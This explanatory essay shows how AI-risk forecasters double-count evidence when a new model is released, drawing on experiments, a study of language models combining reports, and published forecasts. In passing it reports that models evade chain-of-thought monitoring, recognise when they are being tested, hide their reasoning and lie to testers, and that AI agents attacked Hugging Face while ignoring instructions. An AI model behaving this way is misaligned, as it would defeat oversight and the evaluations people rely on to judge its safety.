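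The forecaster also has to compare each finding with what they expected. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, about eleven weeks after Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. He finds this alarming but also calls it the expected baseline. If a forecaster thought the finding equally likely whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even an alarming finding leaves the risk estimate unchanged.

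GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads even these flat scores as losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to control. His argument is about danger at a fixed date, so it could justify a direct change to the risk estimate, but only if the forecaster thinks flat scores are more common in worlds where control eventually fails than in worlds where it succeeds.

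### Splitting a finding that bears on both

Astra's cyber rating is harder to sort. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

To split this finding, the forecaster should first account for its effect on the AGI timeline. A model that can carry out a long attack by itself is more probable in 2026 if AGI will arrive in 2030 than if it will arrive in 2070. If the forecaster already included this difference when judging how probable the release was for each date, as in the 54.2%, the timeline needs no further update.

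Next, the forecaster supposes that AGI arrives in 2036 and asks what the rating would add. In almost every such world, AI will be able to break into well-protected computers by 2036. The conditional risk for that date should already include that ability, so the new information is that the ability came ten years before AGI. Its early arrival could make catastrophe more likely by letting badly behaved models escape before developers have good safeguards. It could also make catastrophe less likely by giving people longer to repair their software and showing governments the problem sooner. If the forecaster thinks this early arrival has a 55% chance in worlds with a catastrophe and a 50% chance in worlds without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, which raises the conditional risk from 54.2% to 56.5%.

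The same method works for findings that seem to be only about dates. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Faster research brings AGI closer, so most of this evidence belongs in the timeline. But even if AGI still arrives in 2036, the estimate might suggest that the last stage before AGI will be very fast, and the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable in that stage. A forecaster who had assumed a slower last stage could therefore also raise their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives in 2036. That increase should reflect only the shorter last stage, since the timeline already accounts for the earlier date.

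### When the date is not a complete screen

Worlds with the same AGI date can differ in why AGI arrived then, and the reason can affect the risk. Kokotajlo made this point in his reply to elifland, using the example of AGI arriving in 2042. He argued that this wouldn't necessarily mean the people who expect slow progress are right, because a ban could have caused the delay.

An impressive release can change the conditional risk for 2042 without giving any evidence about how AI behaves. Suppose half of Lifland's row for 2040–60 consists of worlds where AGI is hard to build, and half of worlds where something interrupts fast progress. Suppose also that the risk is 30% in the hard worlds and 70% in the interrupted ones, which averages to Lifland's 50%. The release and these two risk figures are invented. Rapid progress now is much more likely in the interrupted worlds, so assume the release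 is three times as likely there. After the release, the hard worlds make up a quarter of the row and the interrupted worlds three quarters, which raises the conditional risk for 2040–60 from 50% to 60%.

This does not count the release twice, because the forecaster uses it first to compare dates and then to compare explanations for the same date. The earlier table gave the release a relative probability of 1 for 2040–60, which can be the average of 0.5 in the hard worlds and 1.5 in the interrupted ones. A forecaster who split the 2040–60 row into these two cases before the release would reach the same answer in one calculation, with the conditional risks of 30% and 70% unchanged.

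The release makes late dates look more dangerous, but this has little effect on the overall risk because the release also makes those dates less likely. The row for 2040–60 has a weight of only 18.4% after the release, so adding ten points to its conditional risk raises the total from 54.2% to 56.0%.

The estimated risk if AGI arrives early could fall. Before the release, a forecaster might have thought that AGI by 2030 would require a sudden discovery that nobody understood. If the release shows that steady improvement of familiar methods could be enough, developers may have more experience with the kind of system they eventually build. Lowering the risk for arrival in 2025–30 from 60% to 55% would reduce the total risk by 1.2 percentage points.

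### What seeing GPT-6 should have changed

Now that a GPT-6 exists, suppose the person in Carlsmith's example tries it and decides that it is "scary smart", a phrase Carlsmith left to the reader to interpret. The person's risk estimate should rise from 42% to 50%, the estimate they had already chosen for that case.

Those eight points already include GPT-6's effect on the timeline. The 50% was the person's answer to "how likely is catastrophe if GPT-6 is scary smart?", and a sensible answer had to account for how soon AGI would follow. Someone who moves to 50% and then adds a few points for shorter timelines counts the timeline effect twice, which is the usual mistake in reverse order. If the earlier AGI date alone would raise the estimate from 42% to 46%, the remaining four points cover everything else that the model's intelligence implies about danger.

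Likelihood ratios give the same answer. Worlds where GPT-6 is scary smart account for 40 points (80% of 50%) of the 42% chance of catastrophe. The model therefore had a 95% chance of being scary smart in the catastrophe worlds, compared with 69% in the others. Dividing 95% by 69% gives a ratio of 1.38, which turns odds of 42 to 58 into even odds. This ratio already covers both routes, so the person should not multiply by a separate ratio for the timeline.

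A system card could still justify moving away from 50%, because that figure is an average over all the scary-smart models that GPT-6 might have been. Suppose the person had expected worrying safety findings for half of those models and reassuring findings for the other half, and had put the risk at 58% if the findings were worrying and 42% if they were reassuring. Worrying findings would then justify raising the estimate by eight points. Reassuring findings would bring it back to 42%, where it started, even though the model was as smart as the person feared.

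Sometimes a new model makes forecasters realise that their old conditional risk estimates were too low. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after he published it in 2021, and he says he may have been wrong the first time. He thinks it is better to admit such a mistake than to keep a bad estimate for consistency. But a correction revises the forecaster's earlier judgement, so it also applies to the estimate from before the release.

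The invented forecaster could defend the 70% by doubling the odds in every row of Lifland's table, which would put the risk at 66.9% before the release and 70.1% after it. The release would then account for about three points of the increase, and the correction to the table for the rest. The forecaster would also have to explain why the old conditional risks were wrong, since a strong reaction to the model does not show that they were.

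### Increases that a forecaster can predict

The person in the GPT-6 example shouldn't say 50% yet, even if they know that their risk estimate will probably rise to 50%, because it could also fall. Carlsmith illustrates this with an election. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won is about to read the result in a newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. The expected changes cancel out, so they should stay at 99% until they read the result.

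A predictable increase is legitimate if the possible decreases balance it in this way. In the GPT-6 example, an 80% chance that the risk rises 8 points balances a 20% chance that it falls 32 points, to 10%. In his waterfall example, an 80% chance that the risk of death rises 2 points balances a 20% chance that the sign brings it down 8 points, to zero. The passenger will probably become more worried later, but that is no reason to worry more now.

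The increase must also stop at the conditional risk the forecaster already held. In Carlsmith's example, someone plans a long drive at 3 pm and thinks there is a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. As 3 pm approaches and the trip stays on, the chance of an accident that day rises, but it can rise by only a ninth, because the earlier estimate was already nine tenths of the risk if the trip goes ahead. Once the person is driving, the risk falls as the remaining distance shrinks.

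Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2070 at 60%, and the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it arrives by then and almost zero otherwise. Their overall estimate of catastrophe risk is about 3%. More evidence that AGI will arrive by 2070 should move that estimate toward 5%, but only evidence about how dangerous AGI is could raise it above 5%.

Carlsmith points out that the waterfall pattern depends on what the passenger can hear. In the original example, a big waterfall and a small one sound the same from the one-mile mark. Suppose instead that the passenger would hear a big waterfall from there half the time and never hear a small one. If there is no sign and no roar, the risk of death falls from 8% to 5.3%, even though the passenger now knows there is a waterfall. If there is a roar, the risk rises to 100%.

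Safety tests on AI models are meant to detect danger early. If they can reveal dangerous models, a series of good results should limit how much the risk estimate rises as AGI gets closer, and could lower it. The tests are less useful if models can tell when they are being tested, because a dangerous model could then behave well until the test is over. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and that readers should weigh that absence alongside evidence that the model recognises tests. The more often dangerous models pass, the closer the conditional likelihood ratio of a good result comes to 1, and the more the estimate depends on the timeline alone.

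## Why do people miss it?

The nurse's mistake is easy to see because the two readings of the test strip come seconds apart and look the same. A forecaster may count an AI release twice over several weeks, and the two counts can look different. The first is a change to a date, while the second might be a feeling of alarm, a point in an argument, or a sense that several facts now agree. Psychologists have studied part of this problem in experiments, and writers on AI risk have described other parts from their own experience.

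### Keeping the conclusion and losing the evidence

The invented forecaster might read about the new model in March, move the median AGI date to 2036 and raise the risk estimate to 54%. By June, they think of 2036 simply as when they expect AGI, and forget that the model's release led them to that date. If a colleague then asks how worrying the model is, the forecaster thinks that AGI is close and that the latest model is alarmingly capable, and each fact seems to support the other. They would have to check their notes from March to see that the model was their reason for thinking AGI is close.

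Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, use the term multistage inference for reasoning that passes through an intermediate conclusion. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, call it cascaded inference and study it in criminal trials. Suppose a witness says that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. A juror first has to decide whether the defendant really was there, which depends on the witness's credibility, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. If another witness then reports finding the defendant's coat at the scene, the coat sounds like a new fact, but it adds little to the case for guilt if the juror already believes the first witness. In the same way, a model's frightening abilities add little to the risk estimate of a forecaster who has already concluded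 from them that AGI is near.

Schum and Martin asked people to judge the value of the same evidence in several equivalent ways. When people had to combine a large amount of evidence in their heads, they gave redundant testimony too much weight and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed. These inconsistencies did not occur when people judged the fine logical details of the evidence instead. Asking "how worried am I, all things considered?" is like combining the evidence in one's head, while filling in Lifland's table one row at a time is more like judging the details.

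These results support only part of the explanation. Schum and Martin point out that the weight of one piece of evidence often depends on what a person recalls of the others. If so, we can infer that forgetting would make double counting more likely, but they did not measure this. They compared ways of judging evidence, so their results do not show that people forget where a belief came from.

### Overlooking a shared source

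Even a forecaster with a perfect memory could fail to notice that two considerations overlap. In Enke and Zimmermann's container-guessing experiment, participants who received overlapping messages saw computer A's number by itself and again in three averages. A forecaster who considers both a new model and an estimated AGI date that the model has already changed is in a similar position.

The participants were mostly students at the University of Bonn. They made ten guesses, with five minutes for each, and earned more if they were accurate. Before starting, they had to answer all the control questions correctly, and some questions required them to work out the averages themselves. They therefore knew how the messages overlapped before their first guess.

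Enke and Zimmermann measured the error with a number they call naïveté. It is 0 for someone who recovers the four original signals and 1 for someone who treats the four messages as independent.

Guess = average of the four signals + 3/8 × naïveté × (A's signal − average of the other three)

In the round with signals of 12, 9, 10 and 0, computer A's signal was 5.67 above the average of the others. A naïveté of 1 would add 2.13 to the correct answer of 7.75, and the median guess was 9.1. In another round the correct answer was 71.25 and the median guess was 87.5. When computer A's signal was low, people guessed too low: in one such round the correct answer was about 7,232 and the median guess was 6,200. Because A's signal is as likely to be too high as too low, these errors cancel out on average, but each guess is still too close to the repeated signal.

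The next table gives the median naïveté in six versions of the task, each with 47 participants. The figures are from Enke and Zimmermann's appendix.

| Version of the task | Median naïveté |
|---|---|
| Four separate signals | 0.05 |
| Overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Overlapping messages, triple the reward for accuracy | 0.65 |
| Two computers, one average | 0.00 |
| Two computers, extra overlapping messages | 0.25 |
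| Overlapping messages in five rounds, separate signals in the other five | 0.02 |

Although the median was 0.68, most participants either corrected for the overlap almost completely or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and reasoning scores tended to do better. The error also cost participants money, as they earned about €2.70 less when messages overlapped, almost half of what people typically earned for accuracy.

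Tripling the reward made participants spend longer on each guess, but their guesses were no better. They did better when the problem was reduced to two computers and one average, but the average was then itself the correct answer, so they could copy it. The error returned in the version with extra messages, even though one of the messages was still the correct answer and the arithmetic was no harder.

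Drawing attention to the overlap also worked. In the last version, participants learned about both kinds of message and had instructions to check which kind they had in each round. They got no help with the arithmetic, but the median error almost disappeared. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people have more trouble noticing the overlap and working out what to do about it than doing the arithmetic. A forecaster might therefore gain more from asking what the new AGI date already includes than from thinking about the model for another week.

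### Language models that combine reports

Language models often have to combine texts that come from one source, for example when they answer from search results or work in groups of AI agents. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested six models on puzzles with a known amount of overlap. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source gave three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right.

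The researchers varied the correlation between one report being right and another from the same source being right. At a correlation of 0, the three reports shared a label but were otherwise independent, while at 1 they always agreed, so the second and third added no information. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model the starting probability and described exactly how the reports arose. The correct answer could be calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the reports could have come about.

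The table covers three agreeing reports from one source. It shows how many independent reports they are worth and how many Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, treated them as worth. The last column gives the correct probability of "yes" if the starting probability is 50% and all six reports are "yes".

| Correlation | Correct weight | Haiku's estimated weight | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
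| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 78% |

Each independent report multiplies the odds by 65/35, or 1.86. At a correlation of 1, the six reports count as two independent reports, so the odds are 1.86 squared, or 3.45, and the probability is 78%. Someone who counted them as six independent reports would be 98% sure.

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, but not every model did. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct answer in all but two of the 2,976 puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, gave agreeing reports too little weight and often repeated the starting probability. Two older models that anyone can download, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, had estimated weights of 3.4 and 5.5 at full correlation, where the correct weight is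 1.

Shao and colleagues also tried telling the four commercial models to use only the earliest report from each source. This made Haiku more accurate when the correlation was 0.6 or 1 but less accurate when it was 0 or 0.3. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse at every level except a correlation of 1, because the later reports contained some new information. A forecaster who never changes a risk estimate twice for one release can make the same mistake. If the released model also lies to its testers, for instance, the forecaster would be ignoring direct evidence of danger.

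In another trial, the researchers told the models to answer without showing their reasoning, and the number of nearly exact answers from Haiku fell from 375 out of 998 to 75. This trial came after the main experiment, so the instruction may not explain the whole fall, but the result is consistent with Schum and Martin's finding that people do better when they judge evidence in detail.

### Rehearsing old arguments

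People can also count the same evidence more than once when defending a belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, describes this in a 2007 essay, *One Argument Against An Army*, on the site Read the Sequences. In his example, the invented country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of directing meteors at its cities because the meteors fell near the border, the Sylvanian stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about heavenly vengeance. When someone objects that Sylvania depends on trade with Freedonia, a believer repeats the three reasons, decides that three outweigh one, and feels more confident than before. When someone else objects that Sylvania has no space programme, the believer counts the same three reasons against that objection and again decides that three outweigh one.

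Each objection should have made the believer less confident, even if Sylvania remained the most likely culprit. Suppose the believer starts at even odds, each of the three reasons doubles the odds, each of the two objections halves them, and all five are independent. The three reasons bring the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. The objections should then lower them to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the believer counts all three reasons again after each objection, the odds end at 128 to 1, or more than 99%.

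Reviewing old reasons is harmless if people start again from even odds and count each reason once. They double-count when they add old reasons to a level of confidence that already includes them.

Reassuring news about AI can raise a risk estimate in this way. Suppose the invented forecaster's estimate is 54.2% when a safety test gives a good result. The result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, so it should lower the estimate to 48.6%. The forecaster replies that this is only one result, that AGI may be ten years away, and that the new model is astonishing. If going over those points again feels like enough evidence to double the odds, the estimate rises to 65%. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by answering every worrying result with the same old examples of AI hype.

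Yudkowsky's evidence is an invented story and his impression of how people, including himself, argue. The arithmetic shows why rehearsal is a mistake, but his essay does not measure how common it is or how much it changes people's beliefs.

### Alarm that arrives late

Sometimes a forecaster's feelings take longer to change than their explicit beliefs. Carlsmith describes this as a difference between his head and his gut. He knew that AI had been improving regularly as researchers built larger systems, and he expected language models to get better quickly. When he first used one of the latest models, his gut still reacted as if to a fire alarm.

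He noticed the same thing with a research paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. After reading it, he felt more inclined to believe that we are living in a computer simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it, so he would already have predicted what the paper showed.

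Carlsmith compares this with young men going off to war. If asked beforehand, they might have said that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die. But they didn't expect it at a gut level, or not strongly enough, so the real trenches still shocked them.

A delayed reaction can make old evidence seem new. The hypothetical forecaster became alarmed only after using the model for a week, but was largely reacting to abilities already accounted for in an earlier change to the median date. People can easily mistake the strength of such a feeling for a measure of how much evidence they have yet to count.

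Trevor Levin suggested to Carlsmith the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" for recognising that you already expected what now surprises you. A forecaster can check for this by asking what they would have predicted about the model a month earlier. If they would have predicted everything that now alarms them, the alarm is a poor reason to raise their risk estimate.

Sometimes the estimate needs correcting rather than the gut. A forecaster might have chosen a low estimate because catastrophe felt unreal, and seeing a powerful model could expose that mistake. Carlsmith still thinks disagreement between gut and estimate can be a useful signal, although he now gives less weight to his gut's scepticism about AI risk.

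Carlsmith describes only his own reaction. His account makes a delayed reaction believable, and many readers may recognise it, but it can't show how often such reactions lead people to count a release twice.

### From the laboratory to AI forecasting

Enke and Zimmermann could calculate the correct guess in the container task. Nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, or how much of a forecaster's alarm their new AGI date already accounts for, so we can't use the experimental results to calculate a correction. A median naïveté of 0.68 does not mean that forecasters count 68% of each update twice.

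The size of the error also depended on the task, and was smaller, with a median of 0.39, in a version that gave participants a prior belief and changed several other details. Enke and Zimmermann caution that their results apply to one fairly simple kind of overlap, and that teaching people to notice overlap in one setting might not help them in another. They also found signs of the same error with real newspaper reports of economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast of economic growth and published a different forecast of its own, so readers of both partly got the institute's view twice. That is closer to AI forecasting than guessing what is in a container, but it still concerns one number that would soon be known.

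Experienced forecasters may do better than students, especially if they are used to questioning their own reasoning. But they must track much more than four numbers, and extra messages made the error worse in the laboratory. The experiments cannot show which difference matters more.

People who forecast AI catastrophe are unlikely to learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. In another experiment by Enke and Zimmermann, participants traded imaginary assets and hardly improved, even though they saw after every round what the asset was worth and how much they had gained or lost. People forecasting an AI catastrophe may wait decades to find out whether it happens, and they could learn little from that single outcome about whether 54% or 70% was the better estimate.

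The overlap is also harder to see. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures in some puzzles with a verbal description of how closely the reports were related, Opus matched the answer based on the full figures in only 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. With the figures, both had matched it every time. The models could not have worked out that answer exactly from the description, so the drop does not mean that they double counted. Forecasters have even less information, because no one tells them how closely a model's abilities and their new AGI date are related.

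A researcher could still test whether a forecaster's judgements agree with one another by asking for the same judgement in more than one way, as Schum and Martin did with trial evidence. Forecasters could give their overall risk estimate before and after a release, and separately give their timelines and their risk estimate for each possible AGI date. If someone's overall estimate rose by 20 points when their other answers implied a rise of four, the researcher could ask what accounted for the other 16.

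## How can a reader spot it in published reasoning?

Readers of a forecast usually have only the published text, so they can't ask the author which evidence went into which number. They can still apply five tests to the text. If it omits information required for a test, the right verdict is "cannot tell", which is common for public statements about AI risk.

### Five tests

The simplest test is to hold the date of AGI fixed and ask whether the author's reason for the second increase in risk still applies. The invented forecaster's reason, the model's abilities, does not. If the author has already raised the risk for the earlier date and the reason fails this test, the text gives no support for the second increase. If the reason still applies, as it would if the model lied to its testers, some increase is justified, but the test doesn't show how large it should be.

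The ceiling test compares the author's new total with the conditional risks the author gave before the release. If the total is above the highest of those risks (the ceiling), as the invented 70% is against Lifland's table, something other than dates moved the estimate. That could be direct evidence, a correction of the old risks or double counting. A total below the ceiling proves little, because a small double count can stay under it. The test works only if the figures cover the same outcome and period, since a risk of human extinction by 2100 sets no limit on a risk of "doom" at any date.

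A reader can also list every step in the argument, write the evidence beside it and mark any evidence that appears twice. The invented forecaster's list has two steps, from 50% to 54% and from 54% to 70%, and the model's abilities are the evidence for both. A repeat proves that the author used the evidence more than once, which is legitimate if the steps concern different things. The list can't include evidence that influenced the author but isn't mentioned in the text.

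A reader can test whether each update takes account of the others by reversing their order. Suppose the invented forecaster had spent the week with the model before thinking about dates. The model's abilities suggest that AGI is near, so the forecaster raises the risk estimate from 50% to 54%. Working out a median date of 2036 then adds nothing, because the 54% already reflects that date. The original order gave 70%, but a consistent forecaster would get the same total in either order.

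This works only if the reader judges each step afresh instead of just swapping the multipliers. Doubling the odds first and then multiplying by the timeline's ratio of 1.16 still gives 70.3%, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product. A change in the total is therefore a warning, but the error could be present even without one.

The last test applies when an author cites an expert's opinion or a published forecast. The reader can check whether it is based on the release the author has already used as evidence. If so, the opinion or forecast isn't independent support, though it may still be useful, since the expert could know more about the release than the author does.

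### Lifland on a maths breakthrough

In 2022, AI systems improved suddenly on MATH, a test of competition maths problems. Lifland wrote in an online comment that he now gave advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median date of about 2050. He said the shorter timeline should raise his estimate of AI doom by 2100 "a bit". He guessed that the estimate would end up between 20% and 60%, and added that most of this spread came from working out his views rather than from the breakthrough.

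That last remark makes the comment easy to check. The list has two entries, the breakthrough beside a small change and his own reflection beside a potentially large one, and nothing appears twice. Without the remark, a reader who saw the new median and a risk estimate as high as 60% could easily have attributed both to MATH. Holding the date fixed reveals no problem either, because he never claimed that success at maths problems showed AI to be more dangerous.

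The size of the change is harder to check because the comment includes no earlier risk estimate and no conditional risks. A reader can't tell whether "a bit" meant one point or five. With the table he posted that September, moving the median from 2050 to 2036 added 3.7 points to the risk at any date. The deadline effect would make an estimate for 2100 rise somewhat more, and "a bit" seems a fair description of either increase.

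People can change their estimates a lot just by working out their views, without any news. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Liam Robins, a maths student at George Washington University, raised his estimate from 3% to 8% while discussing a list of arguments with Shapira. A reader who compared only his estimates from before and after the debate, and knew of some model release in the same month, might have wrongly attributed the change to the release.

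### The 17.42% estimate

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, also by Robins and published on 6 August 2026, gives enough numbers for a reader to check nearly every step. Robins first combines his probabilities for the eleven reassuring claims into an "inside view" of 42.2%, then averages that with superforecasters' estimate.

In the inside view, doom happens if either a hostile superintelligence arrives and nobody stops it, or superintelligence arrives without turning hostile and things go badly anyway, which Robins thinks has a 20% chance. The calculation below reproduces his figure. Each factor in the first line is the probability that one of the reassuring claims is false, starting with "AGI isn't coming soon".

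Hostile superintelligence = 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 47.5%

Doom with a hostile superintelligence = 47.5% × 0.70 × 0.99 = 32.9%

Doom without one = (0.95 × 0.99 − 47.5%) × 0.20 = 9.3%

The two kinds of doom add up to 42.2%. With the previous year's percentages, the same calculation gives 37.5%, the figure Robins reported then. He changed three of the probabilities during the year. The table shows how each change affects the inside view when made in the order listed.

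| Reassuring claim | Old and new probability | Evidence Robins cites | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% → 5% | Better AI agents, breakthroughs in maths and computer science | +4.4 |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% → 15% | AI systems that did things they admitted were wrong, and a shift in his philosophical views | +5.0 |
| People would stop a rogue AI in time | 20% → 30% | Incidents short of catastrophe, and the reaction to them | −4.7 |

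The incidents appear twice, once for how AI systems behave and once for how people respond. Both uses would therefore still apply if the date of AGI were fixed. The two effects nearly cancel, so almost all of the increase in the inside view comes from the timeline.

The ceiling test gives the same result. Robins counts a world without AGI soon as safe, so dividing each year's total by the chance of AGI soon gives his conditional risk, which was 37.5% ÷ 0.85, or 44.2%, in 2025 and 42.2% ÷ 0.95, or 44.4%, in 2026. The new total is below the old conditional risk, so the timeline alone could have produced it. The order in which Robins makes the changes affects the separate entries but not the total. The lower probability of moral goodness adds 4.4 points instead of 5.0 if Robins makes that change first.

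His headline figure is a weighted average. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed superforecasters in May and June 2026, and their median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gives their view a weight of 60% and his own 40%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

This is much higher than the previous year's 3.38%, and little of the difference comes from the inside view. In 2025 Robins had multiplied 37.5% by three discounts: 0.75 for humanity's record of surviving predicted dooms, 0.2 for the superforecasters' optimism, and 0.6 for the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials. The next table shows the steps from the old headline figure to the new one, in an order chosen for convenience. As with the claims, another order would divide the increase differently.

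| Step | Reason Robins gives | Headline after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 3.4% |
| Raise the inside view to 42.2% | Progress and incidents, as above | 3.8% |
| Drop the discount for insiders | They may see the risk and carry on anyway, and many have now spoken out | 6.3% |
| Drop the discount for past predictions of doom | Most of those came from cranks, and nobody could observe humanity's extinction | 8.4% |
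| Average with the superforecasters at a weight of 80%, instead of multiplying by 0.2 | The old method was wrong | 9.1% |
| Cut the superforecasters' weight to 60% | They have badly underestimated AI progress | 17.4% |

Two items in this list call for a closer look because Robins had already used similar evidence in the inside view.

One development that can be counted twice is the alarm among insiders. Robins writes that developers and officials are "silent no longer", and mentions an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents from OpenAI. He had already used incidents of this kind to judge how AI behaves. He had also treated the reaction of companies and officials as a reason for hope, but here their alarm helps to remove one. Both uses of the alarm can be right, because worried people are more likely to act in time but can no longer be cited as evidence that there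 is nothing to worry about.

Still, he would be counting the alarm twice if it were his only reason for dropping the discount and insiders had no evidence beyond the incidents he had already used. His best defence is that he says he should never have applied the discount. Developers might keep building dangerous systems because they accept the risk or fear falling behind, and officials might keep quiet out of ignorance or fear for their careers. These explanations don't depend on the incidents. Some of the warnings also came from elsewhere, including repeated ones over the past year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In June the US government had restricted access to two Anthropic models because it feared that foreign adversaries would use them for cyberattacks.

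Robins also only removes a discount and doesn't add a new factor that would push the estimate above the inside view, so the possible error has a limit. If he had kept the 0.6 and applied it to the inside view before averaging, the headline would have been 10.7%, so even a reader who rejects his defence would put the error at no more than about seven points. If the reader accepts it, there is no double counting here, although nobody can know whether he would have reconsidered the discount in a quieter year.

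The other item is progress in mathematics. It helped convince Robins that AGI is coming soon, and he uses it again in his case against the superforecasters, who had given AI only a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal score it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. To see what the second use adds, a reader can hold the AGI date fixed by supposing that the superforecasters now accept his view that AGI is very likely by 2040. Their earlier answers suggest that this would not change their risk estimate much. In the survey Hadshar describes, assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median probability of extinction from 0.225% to 1%. Being wrong about dates therefore can't explain most of the gap between their estimate and his.

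The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad supports the lower weight only if it shows poor judgement about AI in general, including its dangers. Robins makes that argument tentatively, writing that they might miss by a similar margin on risk. He also gives a reason unrelated to maths, which is that superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that are answered early. He calls the 60% largely arbitrary and doesn't say how much of the cut came from the Olympiad. That matters because the cut adds more than eight points to the headline estimate, while the nearer AGI date adds less than two. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the second use is too large.

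The superforecasters answered in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face in July, so their 0.88% can't include it. Averaging the two estimates therefore doesn't count the attack twice, and the estimate that omits it gets 60% of the weight. The omission matters little at these levels. If the attack had led the superforecasters to double their estimate to 1.76%, the headline figure would have risen by only half a percentage point.

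Older evidence influenced both of the averaged estimates, but averaging doesn't compound it as multiplying would. If two people see the same model and both settle on 30%, their average is 30%.

The reversal test can wrongly suggest double counting when an estimate is an average, though. Suppose new evidence of danger arrives with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If Robins applies it to the finished 17.4%, he gets 24.0%. If he and the superforecasters each update first, they move to 52.3% and 1.3%, and the weighted average is 21.7%. Neither calculation counts anything twice. The totals differ because the order of averaging and updating affects the result, so a reader should check whether the estimate is an average before concluding that something was counted twice.

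### Reactions to a single event

Most public statements about AI risk contain far fewer numbers. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an April 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin discusses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and more than 300 pages that the company had written about it. Wiblin (2026) concludes that the model came far ahead of schedule, is a nightmare for computer security and might be great news for alignment. He also gives three reasons not to take its good alignment results at face value.

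If the date of AGI is held fixed, the early arrival no longer affects the risk estimate, but the other findings still can. A model that can hide its reasoning and detect when it is being tested is worrying at any date, while real progress in alignment would be reassuring. Wiblin could therefore justify a second change to the estimate in either direction. But the summary of the episode gives no probability of catastrophe before or after the findings, so a reader cannot tell whether he made one. His best defence is that he keeps the findings separate, so a reader can count each one once.

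The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes a narrower statement by Anthropic about the same model. Anthropic judged the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This claim is about danger, not dates, so it passes the first test. But it covers only what Mythos itself might do, so anyone who uses it to raise their estimate of catastrophe from a future AGI needs a further argument connecting the two risks.

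The attack on Hugging Face produced stronger reactions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, describes a change of mind after it. The author had previously put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, mostly by feel. The attack led to several new conclusions:

- AI agents will ignore ethics and direct instructions if they try hard enough at a task.
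- OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing.
- Very short timelines, of six months to two years, deserve more weight than before.
- Society may therefore react too slowly, even if the attack serves as a warning.

The conclusions about the agents and the company still hold if the date is held fixed. The conclusions about timelines and society overlap, because the author used to rely on society having five to ten years to respond. Someone who raised their risk estimate because timelines are shorter, and again because society lacks time, would be counting the same thing twice, even though the two sound like separate worries.

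The post doesn't show that the author did this, because it gives no new estimate and no conditional risks. The author says only that serious loss of control is now the default path without a strong response, that such a response is probably more likely than not, and that the world will probably still be here in fifty years. The author's best defence is the admission that the old estimate came partly from a wish for an emotionally tolerable position, and that the vividness of the attack removed that protection. If so, much of the change corrects an estimate that was already too low, and the attack prompted the correction more than it provided evidence for it. A reader can't tell how much of the change is correction and how much is a response to new evidence.

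Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, drew on the same attack in a public lecture in Toronto that November. According to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), he told the audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. Each of these statements combines a timeline with an estimate of danger:

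Risk within three years = (probability that AI able to take over exists by then) × (probability that it does take over)

One event can justify raising both factors. Suppose someone starts with factors of 20% and 50%, which multiply to a risk of 10%. The skill of the agents that broke into Hugging Face might raise the first factor to 30%, and their readiness to attack an outside company might raise the second to 60%. The risk would then be 18%, with each feature of the attack counted once. If the agents' skill were the reason for both increases, the second increase would be double counting.

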